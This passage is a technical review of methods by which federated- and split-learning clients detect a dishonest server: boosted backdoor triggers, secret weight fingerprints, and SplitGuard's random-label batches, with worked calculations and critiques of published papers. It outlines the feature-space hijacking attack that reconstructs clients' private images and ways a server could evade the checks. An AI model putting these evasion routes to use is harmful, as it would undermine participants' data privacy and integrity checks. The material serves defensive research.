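Qin and colleagues consider a different possibility, that the server leaves updates out. For example, banks or hospitals might hire an outside company to coordinate training, and that company might drop updates to save computation or to favour one institution over its rivals. The clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the combined update. According to Qin and colleagues, this keeps each update confidential but doesn't prove that the server included it.

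Averaging by an honest server also removes most of an ordinary trap's signal, so Qin and colleagues make their trigger's effect strong enough to survive averaging. If the returned model doesn't respond to the trigger, the server has probably omitted or altered the client's update.

Model owners had already used planted backdoors to mark ownership, sometimes planting them as clients in a federation, and researchers had proposed them as a way for users to check that a server deleted their data. An ownership mark has to last, but Qin and colleagues want a trigger that is easy to detect for one round and then disappears.

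Each client creates its own private trigger, a patch of 2 × 2 pixels with a random position and colour, and stamps it on 10% of its data. In each round, one client secretly acts as the verifier. Its update takes the form of a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change with each weight, which the server averages with the others and subtracts from the model. The verifier prepares it in four steps:

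1. It computes its ordinary gradient, $g_v$, on clean data.
2. It takes a trial step, $w' = w_t - \eta g_v$, where η is the learning rate. This is its best guess at the next shared model.
3. It computes a second gradient, $g_{\text{bd}}$, at $w'$, using only the stamped samples.
4. It sends the sum $\hat{g}_v = g_v + b\, g_{\text{bd}}$, where *b* is a boosting factor. In the experiments, *b* is 10.

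After the server averages the gradients of *n* clients, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = \Big(w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\Big) - \frac{\eta\, b}{n}\, g_{\text{bd}}$$

The part in brackets is the model that ordinary training would have produced, and the last term is the trigger. Suppose a weight that controls the response to the patch starts at 0 and clean training doesn't affect it. If the verifier trained alone, its trigger gradient would raise the weight to 0.5. With ten clients and no boost, averaging reduces that to 0.05. With a boost of 10, the weight reaches the full 0.5. If the server drops the verifier's update, the weight stays at 0.

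The verifier then computes the share of stamped samples that get the target label. Qin and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but it is the same as the Trigger Influence Score. If the share is at least 0.7, the verifier accepts the round. Otherwise it reports that the server omitted or altered its update.

The boost in the experiments was probably much larger than tenfold. Qin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for clean data and raised it to 0.5 or 2.0 for planting the trigger, 50 or 200 times as high. Their update equation has only one learning rate, so it doesn't show how the two adjustments combine. The surviving signal depends on *b*/*n*, but they don't state how many clients took part, so readers can't tell how large a federation could be for a factor of 10 to work.

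### Results and forgetting

Qin and colleagues tested the scheme for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used a different network for each dataset and ran every test with both IID and non-IID clients (Dirichlet α = 0.5). Under honest aggregation, the success rate stayed above 0.7 on all three datasets. When the server dropped the verifier's update in every tenth round, the rate fell to about 10% in those rounds. Qin and colleagues call this random guessing, which is correct for the two datasets with ten classes, but guessing on CIFAR-100 would score 1%.

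The gap between more than 70% and about 10% is wide enough that a threshold is easy to choose. The verifier can also widen the gap by boosting more, whereas a client looking for favouritism has to keep its trigger weak enough for an honest average to remove. The evidence is mostly plots, though, and Qin and colleagues don't report error rates at other thresholds.

The scheme depends on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose a behaviour that later training doesn't reinforce. If a trigger from the client's last turn were still active, the client would find it in the returned model even if the server had dropped the client's new update. Old triggers from other clients could also accumulate and damage the model.

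To check this, Qin and colleagues tested one client's model, updated only with clean gradients, on every client's stamped samples. The success rate never rose above 0.7. The shared model responded strongly only to the current verifier's trigger. These results show that old triggers don't pass the test, though they may still have some effect. At the end of training, each client fine-tunes its own copy on clean data to remove any backdoor that remains, and the final accuracy is close to that of ordinary FedAvg.

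Forgetting also limits how often a client can check, because each trigger needs time to fade before the client's next turn. A larger federation allows more rounds for this, but it also dilutes the trigger more, so the verifier needs a stronger boost.

### The schedule and the chance of detection

The server must not know which client is verifying, or it could include that client's update and drop any of the others. Secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing the verifier's boosted update, and the verification schedule is secret. Before training, each client gets a different number $\pi_i$ between 0 and *n* − 1, through a cryptographic shuffle or from a trusted dealer. A client verifies in round *t* if $\pi_i \equiv t \pmod n$. With ten clients, the one holding the number 3 verifies in rounds 3, 13, 23 and so on. Having only one verifier per round also prevents the triggers from interfering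 with each other.

Suppose the server omits a fraction ρ of the clients in each of *k* rounds. In any one round, the verifier is among them with probability ρ. Qin and colleagues treat the rounds as independent, which gives

$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

If the server omits a tenth of the clients for 100 rounds, it escapes detection with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.0000266. The chance of detection is therefore 99.997%, which agrees with the paper's claim of more than 99.99%. The chance of detection first exceeds 99.99% after 88 rounds.

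Under this schedule, a client that has just verified can't verify again until all the others have had a turn, so the rounds aren't independent. This can help or harm the clients, depending on how the server chooses which ones to attack.

The formula underestimates the chance of detection when the server omits the same clients every round. If it always omits the same two of 20 clients, the chance of detection after ten rounds is 76%, compared with 65% if the rounds were independent. Detection is certain by round 19, because at least one of the two must have had its turn by then.

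The formula is exact because the server makes a new random selection every round, so the rounds are independent even though the order of the verifiers is fixed.

The formula can be badly wrong if the server can identify the verifier. The verifier has to broadcast its verdict, and Qin and colleagues don't explain how it can do so without revealing itself. A server that can identify the sender can behave honestly for the first *n* rounds and learn the whole order in which clients verify, which then repeats. After that, it can drop any client except the current verifier with no chance of detection.

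A new secret order for each cycle would only partly solve this, because the server could still safely omit a client after its turn until the cycle ends. It would be better for every client to send an encrypted message in every round, with only the verifier's containing a real verdict.

The formula also assumes that the test makes no errors. If an honest round had a 1% chance of falling below the 0.7 threshold, the clients would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds. The other clients can't check an accusation, because only the verifier knows its trigger, so a dishonest institution could falsely report an omission to discredit the server.

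### What each reading misses

At a score of 0.95, El Mestari and colleagues' client would raise an alarm, while Qin and colleagues' verifier would accept the round. Each way of interpreting the score therefore misses the manipulation that the other detects.

| What the orchestrator does | Ordinary trigger | Boosted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all updates honestly | Low score, no alarm | High score, accepted |
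| Returns the client's own update alone | High score, alarm | High score, accepted |
| Leaves the client's update out | Low score, no alarm | Low score, alarm |
| Leaves another client's update out | Almost unchanged, no alarm | Slightly stronger trigger, accepted |

The entries for the ordinary trigger assume that honest averaging removes it, but the five-client results cast doubt on this. They also describe the single-target attack, and the ordinary trigger is much worse at separating honest from dishonest rounds when the orchestrator combines a group of targets.

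A boosted trigger can't reveal targeted overfitting of the verifier, because the attack only makes the trigger stronger. It also can't protect other clients from overfitting, because the verifier checks only the model it receives. A server can send the verifier an unmanipulated model and send manipulated ones to other clients, who would then be wrongly reassured when the verifier accepts its own.

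The ordinary trigger lets a client check every round without help from the others. But in Qin and colleagues' scheme, a client in a federation of 20 checks only one round in 20. If the server omits that client's update in a single round and doesn't know the schedule, the chance of detection is 5%. The 99.997% figure applies to a server that omits a tenth of the clients for a long time.

One trigger can't easily reveal both omission and favouritism. To reveal an omission, it must produce a high score after honest averaging, which leaves little room for the score to rise if the orchestrator favours the client. A client could plant a trigger of medium strength and treat both very low and very high scores as suspicious, but a model's choice of label tends to switch abruptly once the trigger is strong enough. The client would need to know the other clients' influence quite precisely to keep the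 score in the middle after honest averaging.

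## Can a secret pattern in the weights replace poisoned data?

Label flipping and backdoor triggers both plant their signal through the training data, so the client has to mislabel some samples and train long enough for the model to learn them. With a fingerprint, the client instead trains on unaltered data, adds a small secret vector to the resulting weights before sending them, and measures how much of that vector is present in the model the server returns. The fingerprint is a planted signal but not a trap input, because the client never has to run the returned model on any sample.

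### Adding and reading the fingerprint

Let *g* be the change that local training made to the weights, and *s* a secret vector with one entry per weight. In the version that El Mestari and colleagues propose, the client does the following:

1. It finishes its local training as usual.
2. It adds the fingerprint, multiplied by a small strength α, and sends $\tilde g = g + \alpha s$.
3. It receives the global update *G* and computes the inner product $\langle G, s\rangle$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.
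4. It raises an alarm if the inner product is above a threshold.

Suppose training changes a model's four weights by (0.2, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1), and the fingerprint *s* is (1, −1, 1, −1). Their inner product is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so training alone produces no reading. With α = 0.25, the client adds α*s* = (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) to the update, which raises the inner product to 1. If the orchestrator returns this update alone, the client reads 1. If the orchestrator averages it with 19 others of equal weight whose inner products with *s* are 0, the client reads 1/20, or 0.05.

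The reading therefore roughly equals the client's share of the aggregate. The test needs no extra passes over the data. It takes one multiplication per weight, which is much faster than running a model on images.

Under FedAvg, the orchestrator returns whole weights, so the client should subtract the model it received in the previous round before taking the inner product. The published algorithm omits this step, so a client that reuses the same fingerprint would find copies from earlier rounds still in the weights, because the other clients' training is unlikely to remove them. With 20 clients and an honest orchestrator, the inner product would rise by 0.05 each round and pass a threshold of 0.1 by the third.

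### Why a random vector works

The four-weight example was arranged so that training and the fingerprint didn't overlap. In a large model, a random vector does this almost automatically. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, give the size of the remaining overlap. They consider the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a random direction and any independent vector in *d* dimensions, the cosine approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*:

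$$\frac{\langle s, v\rangle}{\|s\|\,\|v\|} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{d}\right)$$

The typical overlap is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 for a model with 1,000 weights and 0.0003 for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. The normal approximation is already very good at the smaller size. Andrew and colleagues simulated a million cosines with *d* = 1,000, and a sensitive statistical test detected no difference from a normal distribution.

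They use this to measure how much a model reveals about the clients that trained it. They add canary clients, which send random vectors instead of real updates, and later look for those vectors in the model. In one experiment, they trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million weights on data from 341,000 clients, 167 per round. When they could see the model's change in every round and added no privacy noise, they easily separated the 1,000 canaries that had taken part from 1,000 that hadn't.

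This was easy because the expected signal was at least about twelve times the noise. No real client could send a longer update than a canary did, so the cosine between a canary and its round's average should have been at least about 1/167, or 0.006, while the noise was about 0.0005. But a canary client sends only its random vector, while an honest client has to hide a much weaker one inside a useful update.

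### Setting the threshold

El Mestari and colleagues calculate the threshold before training begins, from the model's size and four chosen numbers: the sparsity (the fraction of weights that carry the fingerprint), the target strength $S_{\text{target}}$, the client's expected share *f* and a safety margin γ. With *k* the number of weights that carry the fingerprint, they set

$$\alpha = \frac{S_{\text{target}}}{k}, \qquad \tau_{\text{dot}} = \gamma f S_{\text{target}}, \qquad \tau_{\cos} = \min(1, \gamma f)$$

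The client raises an alarm if the inner product exceeds $\tau_{\text{dot}}$ or the cosine exceeds $\tau_{\cos}$.

Suppose there are 20 equal clients, the model has 11 million weights, and a thousandth of them carry the fingerprint, so *k* = 11,000. With a target strength of 1 and a margin of 2:

- The strength α is 1/11,000, or about 0.00009.
- The expected honest reading is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.
- The threshold is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.
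- A single-target attack gives a reading of 1, ten times the threshold.

This α matches one of the strengths El Mestari and colleagues use to measure the effect on the shared model's accuracy, but it is well below the 0.001 to 0.01 they recommend elsewhere in the paper.

The calculation assumes clients participate equally. A client with 15% of the data would measure 0.15 in an honest round and raise a false alarm every time. If it knows how much data the others have, it could set *f* to 0.15.

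A bigger problem is that the threshold formula has no term for noise. If the fingerprint consists of *k* random entries of +1 or −1, the noise in the inner product is the length of the returned change times the square root of the sparsity. The table applies this to the example.

| Length of the averaged change | Noise (standard deviation) | False alarms, threshold 0.1 | False alarms, threshold 0.5 |
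|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 6% | practically none |
| 2 | 0.06 | 21% | practically none |
| 5 | 0.16 | 38% | 0.2% |

The lengths are illustrative, and a client would have to measure its own. In all three cases, a threshold of 0.5 works much better against a single-target attack than a threshold of twice the honest reading. The argument for a lower threshold is that a group-target attack gives a weaker signal, since two equal targets out of 20 would each give a reading of only 0.5.

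### Two errors of scale

The formula for α works only if the entries of *s* are +1 or −1. The fingerprint's inner product with itself is then *k*, and α*k* equals the target strength. But El Mestari and colleagues define *s* in their appendix as a vector of length 1, and they also suggest a random unit vector as one option in the main text. The inner product of a unit vector with itself is 1, so a single-target attack would give a reading of α, which in the example is 0.00009, about 1,100 times smaller than the threshold of 0.1. A client that used the appendix's vector with the algorithm's α would miss every attack unless noise happened to trigger an alarm.

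With a unit vector, the client should set α equal to the target strength. A target of 1 is then far too strong, because it would add a vector of length 1 to an update whose own length may be only 2, whereas the version with 11,000 entries of ±1 adds a vector of length 0.0095.

The cosine threshold has a different flaw. Setting it at γ*f* makes sense only if the cosine would be close to 1 when the orchestrator returns the client's update alone. That requires the fingerprint to be much larger than the rest of the update, which would ruin the client's contribution to training. With a fingerprint of length 0.0095 in an update of length 2, the cosine in a single-target round is about 0.005, well below the threshold of 0.1, so the cosine test never raises an alarm.

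In this example, a cosine of 0.005 is still easy to recognise because the noise is only 0.0003. The problem is the published threshold, which a client could replace with a cosine threshold of about 0.0015, five times the noise.

### Measuring a share

Unlike a single trigger, a fingerprint can reveal both omission and favouritism under plain averaging, because its reading is proportional to the client's share. With 20 clients, the client expects a reading of 0 if the orchestrator left out its update, 0.05 times the target strength after honest averaging, and the full target strength after a single-target attack.

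At a target strength of 1, noise of 0.06 hides the difference between readings of 0 and 0.05. If the client raises the target to 10, readings of 0, 0.05 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and 10 while the noise stays the same, so the client can distinguish all three. The fingerprint's length is then 0.095, about 5% of an update of length 2. El Mestari and colleagues don't propose this use and look only for high readings.

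*Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) proposes a related mark for detecting whether the server omitted a client's update. Homomorphic encryption allows a server to add up updates without decrypting them, so a client can't directly prove that its update is in the total. The client therefore embeds a watermark in its encrypted update. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and the model's owner decrypts the total and looks for the watermark. If the watermark survives, that is evidence that the server included the update, as with Qin and colleagues' boosted trigger. The client must trust the owner's report of the result, unless the client is the owner.

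### Making the vector, and keeping it secret

El Mestari and colleagues suggest three ways to generate a fingerprint. They don't report separate results for each, so the choice has to be based on their reasoning and on the geometry.

A *sparse* fingerprint changes only a small set of weights, and the paper recommends it as the least disruptive to training. The paper describes this fingerprint as binary, which could mean every selected weight gets the same positive push. The client's reading would then include the sum of the ordinary changes at those positions. If training moved most of those weights upwards, the client would see a signal unrelated to the fingerprint. Random signs avoid this, and the appendix does specify entries that average zero.

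Several clients can use sparse fingerprints at once. If each client uses 11,000 of 11 million positions, two clients would share about 11 on average. The appendix is wrong to treat any overlap as improbable at this size, but sharing 11 of 11,000 positions hardly affects either client's reading.

A *random unit vector* changes every weight by a tiny amount. According to El Mestari and colleagues, this makes it more robust under aggregation. For the same length, its signal is no stronger on average than a sparse vector's, but its noise is more predictable because a sparse vector may land on weights that training changes a lot.

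The remaining option is to *derive the vector from the client's identifier* with a hash function, which turns each input into a fixed but random-looking output. The client can then regenerate the vector when needed, and El Mestari and colleagues add that clients can more easily calibrate their tests together. But the orchestrator assigns or at least knows the identifiers. If it also knows the hash function, which is normally public, it can compute the fingerprint and remove 95% of it from a single-target model. The client would then measure 0.05 and wrongly conclude that the orchestrator had averaged honestly. A vector derived from an identifier alone therefore lacks the secrecy that the method requires by definition.

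The client can keep the convenience by adding a secret key. *PPFL-RDSN* (2025), a system for reconstructing images with federated learning, uses such a key to generate a sparse watermark. A pseudorandom function, whose outputs are unpredictable without the key, determines which weights carry the mark and whether each gets a plus or a minus sign. An auditor with the key regenerates the pattern and checks how closely the model's weights match it.

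In that system, all clients share one key, so their marks line up and reinforce each other in the average. This helps to mark a model that they own together, but it would defeat a test for selective aggregation, as a trigger shared by all clients probably does. For that test, each client would need its own key. A client could also feed the round number into the function to get a new fingerprint each round, so that traces of earlier fingerprints would barely affect the reading.

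### Comparing with earlier rounds

A client that doesn't calculate a threshold in advance can compare each reading with the average of its past readings and raise an alarm when the new one is much higher. El Mestari and colleagues recommend this when participation varies or the clients' data changes over time, because the client doesn't have to know its expected share. They warn that the method needs enough history and may detect an attack late. They don't say how much higher the reading has to be.

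If ten honest rounds each give a reading of 0.05 and the orchestrator then starts a single-target attack, the reading jumps to 1, which is 20 times the previous average. But if the client keeps adding new readings to the average μ, this ratio soon shrinks. After ten attacked rounds, μ is 0.525, and a reading of 1 is less than twice as high. The client should therefore stop updating μ once a reading looks suspicious.

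This variant can't detect an attack that begins in round 1, because all the readings are then equally high. In El Mestari and colleagues' threat model, the orchestrator targets the same client in every round, so the comparison with history would fail on its own. They suggest combining it with a fixed threshold, which would detect such an attack.

### Results with a single target

With one target among five clients, fingerprinting detected the attack in round 1 on all five datasets. It classified every round correctly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, PATHMNIST and EUROSAT, but its accuracy on MNIST was 0.75. El Mestari and colleagues call it the most reliable of their methods against a single-target attack. It largely fails when the attack targets a group of clients, and its F1 score on MNIST is only about 0.50 with 20 clients.

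On MNIST, the recall was 1.0 and the precision 0.667. The test missed no attacks, but it flagged half of the honest rounds if there were as many honest rounds as attacked ones. El Mestari and colleagues don't explain why the easiest dataset gave the worst result. MNIST was the only one of the five datasets on which the clients trained a small network instead of ResNet-18, and smaller models have noisier cosines. But the threshold algorithm makes the fingerprint longer when fewer weights carry it, which should cancel the extra noise if the sparsity stayed the same. The paper doesn't give the threshold, strength or type of vector used to get these scores, so readers can't check other explanations.

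As with label flipping, comparing the weights directly would detect a single-target attack under plain averaging just as well. The more useful result is that the secret pattern raised no false alarms on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, where label flipping flagged nearly every honest round according to one of the paper's two tables.

### Which optimisers break the method

El Mestari and colleagues state that the orchestrator must receive and return the same kind of object, either weights or gradients. They say FedProx is incompatible because it receives gradients and returns weights. This appears to be a mistake, since in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018), which introduced FedProx, clients send weights and the server averages them. FedProx adds a term to the local loss that keeps each client's model close to the one it received, but this doesn't affect how a fingerprint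 passes through the average.

A mismatch of this kind wouldn't be a serious obstacle anyway. *SCAFFOLD* (2019) describes a method that corrects for differences between clients' data. The server uses the clients' updates to adjust its own weights, then sends out those weights with a correction term, although El Mestari and colleagues class the method with those that average gradients. The client can recover the change by subtracting the previous model from the new one.

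FedOpt is the difficult case. El Mestari and colleagues' 2025 preprint listed both FedOpt and FedProx as incompatible. The published version drops FedOpt from the list and reports fingerprinting experiments with it, without explaining the change. In Reddi and colleagues' algorithm, clients send weight differences and receive weights, which subtraction can handle. But adaptive versions, such as FedAdam, also rescale each weight's change separately, so the reading is no longer proportional to the client's share.

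In the first round of FedAdam with the earlier settings, every weight moves by 0.10, and only the direction depends on the updates. A fingerprint therefore has an effect only where it reverses the direction a weight would have moved in training. Suppose again that the changes have a length of 2 and are normally distributed over 11 million weights, and that the fingerprint has a target strength of 1.

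| | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average of 20 clients | 7 | 0.0002 |
| Single-target attack | 132 | 0.0038 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 10 | 0.0003 |

The client can still tell the two cases apart, but not with the published thresholds. An inner product above 0.1 would occur in nearly three quarters of honest rounds, and a cosine above 0.1 would never occur. The client can't simply recalculate the threshold for the inner product, because its value depends on the server's learning rate. The cosine doesn't depend on that rate, so a threshold based on the noise, such as the 0.0015 suggested above, would work in this round under both FedAvg and FedAdam.

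Later rounds are harder to predict. With these settings, only a tenth of each new movement enters FedAdam's running average, and the rest of the average comes from earlier rounds. A new fingerprint would therefore be weaker in the returned model, while a reused one would build up even if the orchestrator were honest.

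## How do traps work in split learning, where the server trains part of the model?

In federated learning, each client trains a complete copy of the model, but in split learning the client trains only the first few layers and the server trains the rest. Label flipping and backdoor triggers don't work here in their usual form, because the client has no complete model to run on its trap inputs. But the server has to reply to every batch of training data, and a client can use wrong labels to test those replies. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) proposed such a test in *SplitGuard* and believe it was the first attempt to detect a server that takes control of what the client's layers learn.

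### One training step

For each batch, the client and server do the following:

1. The client runs its samples through its own layers and sends the outputs to the server, together with the labels.
2. The server runs those outputs through the remaining layers and computes the loss.
3. The server works backwards through its layers, adjusts them, and sends the client a gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each of the client's outputs.
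4. The client continues backwards through its own layers and adjusts them too.

Several clients take turns, each starting from the layers the previous client trained. Because the server does most of the computation, the method suits clients with modest hardware. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how split learning lets smaller companies adapt large language models to private data without running the whole model themselves.

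In a variant called U-shaped split learning, the client also keeps the last layers and computes the loss itself, so its labels stay private. This doubles the communication. Liu and colleagues consider this variant essential for language models, because each word's label is the next word, so sending the labels would reveal the text.

In both versions, the client's first layers learn only from the gradients the server sends. If the server computes those gradients from a different loss, it trains the client's layers for a different task. Erdoğan and colleagues call this training hijacking.

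### An attack that ignores the labels

*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) introduced the best-known example, the feature-space hijacking attack. The server needs public data of the same kind as the client's, such as photographs of other people's faces if the client holds photographs of faces. It uses this data to train an encoder, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. It then trains the client's layers to produce outputs that resemble the encoder's codes, so the decoder can turn those outputs into approximate copies of the client's private images.

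To do the steering, the server trains another network, *D*, to estimate the probability that a code came from its own encoder. If *f* stands for the client's layers and *x* for a private sample, the server's gradients push the client's layers to reduce

$$L_f = \log\big(1 - D(f(x))\big)$$

This loss falls as the client's outputs become harder to tell apart from the encoder's codes. It doesn't depend on the sample's label, and SplitGuard exploits this.

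Pasquini and colleagues obtained accurate copies of MNIST and FashionMNIST images within about 1,000 batches, and needed about 3,000 for photographs of celebrities. The attack still worked when the public face images came from a collection with a different makeup, and it could approximate a handwritten digit that was missing from the public data. U-shaped split learning doesn't prevent the attack, because the server can send made-up values to the client's last layers and ignore the gradients that come back.

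A client may not detect the attack by asking the server to test the model's accuracy, because the server can also train an honest model on the same client outputs and use that model for the test.

Erdoğan and colleagues also considered letting the client train a simple classifier on the outputs of its own layers. They compared honest training with an extreme case in which the server trained on random labels. On MNIST, the client's classifier reached 92.1% accuracy after honest training and 91.5% after training on random labels; on CIFAR-10, it reached 28.3% and 28.9%. A real attacker would be even harder to catch this way, because it wants the client's outputs to retain as much information about the images as possible, including their class.

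### Sending a batch with random labels

SplitGuard tests whether the labels affect the server's gradients. The client ignores the first *N* batches, because a new model behaves almost randomly. It then makes each later batch fake with probability $P_F$, by giving random labels to a share $B_F$ of the samples.

The client stores the resulting gradients of its first layer in a set *F*, but doesn't use them to update its layers. It randomly divides the gradients from ordinary batches into two sets, $R_1$ and $R_2$. These two sets differ only by chance, so the client can use them to estimate how much gradients vary when the labels are correct.

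An honest server's gradients change when a label is wrong because the model has learned to predict the correct one. Suppose a model chooses between two classes and gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. With the usual classification loss, the error signal at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the labelled ones. For the correct label, that is (0.9, 0.1) − (1, 0) = (−0.1, 0.1). For the wrong label, it is (0.9, 0.1) − (0, 1) = (0.9, −0.9), which is nine times as large and points the opposite way. A model that has learned nothing gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so the two signals are the same size.

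SplitGuard therefore measures two differences between sets of gradients. The first, *d*(*A*, *B*), is the difference between their average lengths. The second, θ(*A*, *B*), is the angle in radians between the sum of the gradients in *A* and the sum of those in *B*:

$$d(A,B) = |\ell_A - \ell_B|, \qquad \cos\theta(A,B) = \frac{s_A \cdot s_B}{\|s_A\|\,\|s_B\|}$$

Here $\ell_A$ is the average length of the gradients in *A* and $s_A$ is their sum, and likewise for *B*. If *R* contains all the ordinary gradients, from both $R_1$ and $R_2$, the client computes

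$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\, d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\, d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \varepsilon}$$

The first product measures how much the fake gradients differ from the ordinary ones, and the second measures how much ordinary gradients differ from each other. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose the client's first layer has two weights, and the client has stored one gradient in each ordinary set, (4, 3) in $R_1$ and (4.8, 2) in $R_2$. Their lengths are 5 and 5.2, and the angle between them is 14°. When the client then sends a fake batch, an honest server's reply produces the gradient (0, 8), and a hijacking server's reply produces (4.5, 2.8).

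| | Honest server | Hijacking server |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the fake gradient | 8 | 5.3 |
| *d*(*F*, *R*) | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| θ(*F*, *R*) | 1.054 (60°) | 0.040 (2°) |
| *d*($R_1$, $R_2$) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| θ($R_1$, $R_2$) | 0.249 (14°) | 0.249 (14°) |
| *S* | 0.970 | −0.104 |

For the honest server, *S* is (1.054 × 2.9 − 0.249 × 0.2) / 3.1 = 0.970. The hijacking server's gradient resembles an ordinary gradient, so *S* is close to zero.

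The formula also explains why scores are unstable during an attack. If *w* is *d*(*F*, *R*) divided by the sum of the two length differences, then, ignoring ε,

$$S = w\,\theta(F,R) - (1-w)\,\theta(R_1,R_2)$$

With the honest server, *w* is 0.94, so the angle of the fake gradient dominates. During an attack, both length differences are due to chance, so *w* can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Erdoğan and colleagues found that scores varied more when the server was hijacking the client.

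### Turning the score into a decision

*S* always lies between −π and π, but its typical value under honest training depends on the model and the task. To make a threshold easier to choose, SplitGuard puts *S* through a squashing function, which compresses it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$SG = \sigma(\alpha S)^{\beta}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A larger α brings more of the positive values close to 1, while a larger β lowers any score that isn't already close to 1. Erdoğan and colleagues used α = 7 and β = 1. With these settings, the honest server in the example scores 0.999 and the hijacking server 0.325.

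They set the threshold at 0.9, which corresponds to an *S* of about 0.31. When *w* is close to 1, the fake gradients must therefore point at least 18° away from the ordinary ones for the server to pass. They tested three rules for deciding when low scores should count as an attack:

- *Fast* raises an alarm as soon as one score after an early starting point is below 0.9.
- *Avg-k* raises an alarm if the average of the last *k* scores is below 0.9. They tried *k* = 10 and *k* = 20.
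- *Voting* divides the scores into groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the group averages are below 0.9.

A low score can also mean that the model hasn't learned enough for wrong labels to matter. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest that the client compare the model's ordinary accuracy, *A*, with its expected accuracy on a fake batch, $A_F$. With *L* classes, they estimate this as

$$A_F = A(1 - B_F) + \frac{B_F(1 - A)}{L}$$

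With ten classes and a quarter of the labels randomised, a model with 20% accuracy on real data should have about 17% accuracy on a fake batch. These figures are so close that a low SplitGuard score is only weak evidence of manipulation. The client should randomise more labels or, if it already randomises all of them, wait until the model is more accurate. At 90% accuracy on real data, the expected accuracy on a fake batch is 68%, so a low score is much more suspicious.

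This advice has a weakness in U-shaped split learning, where the client measures the accuracy itself. If a hijacking server sends made-up values to the client's last layers, the accuracy stays near chance, and a client following the advice would keep waiting during the attack. The client needs a deadline after which low accuracy also counts as a reason to leave. The three rules in the experiments didn't include this accuracy check.

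### How well SplitGuard worked

Erdoğan and colleagues ran 100 attacked and 100 honest training runs on each of four image datasets. About one in ten of the batches the client sent was fake, with all its labels randomised. They studied only the first epoch (the first pass over the training data), when the model has learned least and detection is hardest.

All the rules detected the attack in every attacked run. The false alarms differed widely:

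| Rule | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average detection point, share of epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 2% to 12% |
| Avg-10 | 0% | 3% | 29% | 75% | 14% to 20% |
| Avg-20 | 0% | 1% | 21% | 45% | 24% to 33% |
| Voting | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55% to 70% |

The percentages under each dataset are the share of honest runs in which the client wrongly reported an attack. On CIFAR-100, a client using Fast would abandon nine out of ten honest servers. Voting reduces this to about one in nine, but the client takes more than half an epoch to stop an actual attack.

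False alarms are more common on harder tasks because random labels make less difference to a model that is usually wrong. Without fake batches, the model reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST after three epochs, but only 36.5% on CIFAR-100. On every dataset, the angle between the fake and ordinary gradients was larger than the angle between the two sets of ordinary gradients, but the difference shrank from around 60° on MNIST to around 30° on FashionMNIST and 10° on the CIFAR datasets.

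The reported CIFAR-100 detection times may be too early. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the times for Voting correspond to about 500 batches after SplitGuard starts, which is long enough to collect 50 scores. On CIFAR-100, the time is about 500 batches in total, even though SplitGuard was set to skip the first 100. If the reported time leaves out those 100 batches, the average detection point is 78% of the way through the epoch instead of 65%.

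When the client used Fast, the images the attacker had reconstructed by the time of detection were little more than noise, but they were clearer under the slower rules. On the CIFAR datasets, even Voting stopped the attack before the images showed the distinguishing features of the originals. The reconstructions of MNIST and FashionMNIST were more accurate after the same number of batches. Voting took about 516 batches on these two datasets, roughly half the 1,000 batches within which Pasquini and colleagues obtained accurate copies. Erdoğan and colleagues judged the images by eye and didn't report a numerical measure of how much private information had leaked.

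They also tested a server that averaged the hijacking loss with the ordinary classification loss. The labels then influenced the gradients somewhat, which raised the scores, but all the rules still detected every attack. The server can average the losses only if it has the labels.

SplitGuard added a moderate amount of work for the client. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 24.2 seconds with it and 19.7 seconds without it. The client doesn't have to store every gradient, only a running sum and an average length for each of the three sets.

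### A different use for wrong labels

In SplitGuard, the client checks whether wrong labels change the server's gradients, and it becomes suspicious if they don't. This check doesn't require any model to learn the wrong labels. Label flipping in federated averaging, by contrast, tests whether the effect of wrong labels remains after averaging.

Dilution therefore doesn't affect SplitGuard, which works even with a single client. The client also has $R_1$ and $R_2$ from the same training run as a basis for comparison, while a client using label flipping needs scores from honest rounds to set its threshold. SplitGuard still needs a threshold, and the false alarms on CIFAR-100 show that 0.9 doesn't suit every task.

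Erdoğan and colleagues argue that training hijacking doesn't exist in federated learning, because a client there has the whole model and can check its accuracy. That check would expose a server that had abandoned the agreed task, but not targeted overfitting, because an overfitted model does very well on the client's own data. El Mestari and colleagues suggest that targeted overfitting could make training hijacking possible in federated learning, but they don't test this.

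SplitGuard can't detect selective aggregation. In a hybrid called split federated learning, clients train their layers in parallel and a second server averages those layers. If that server favoured one client in the average, the gradients would still depend on the labels, so SplitGuard would not flag the manipulation.

### Attacks since SplitGuard

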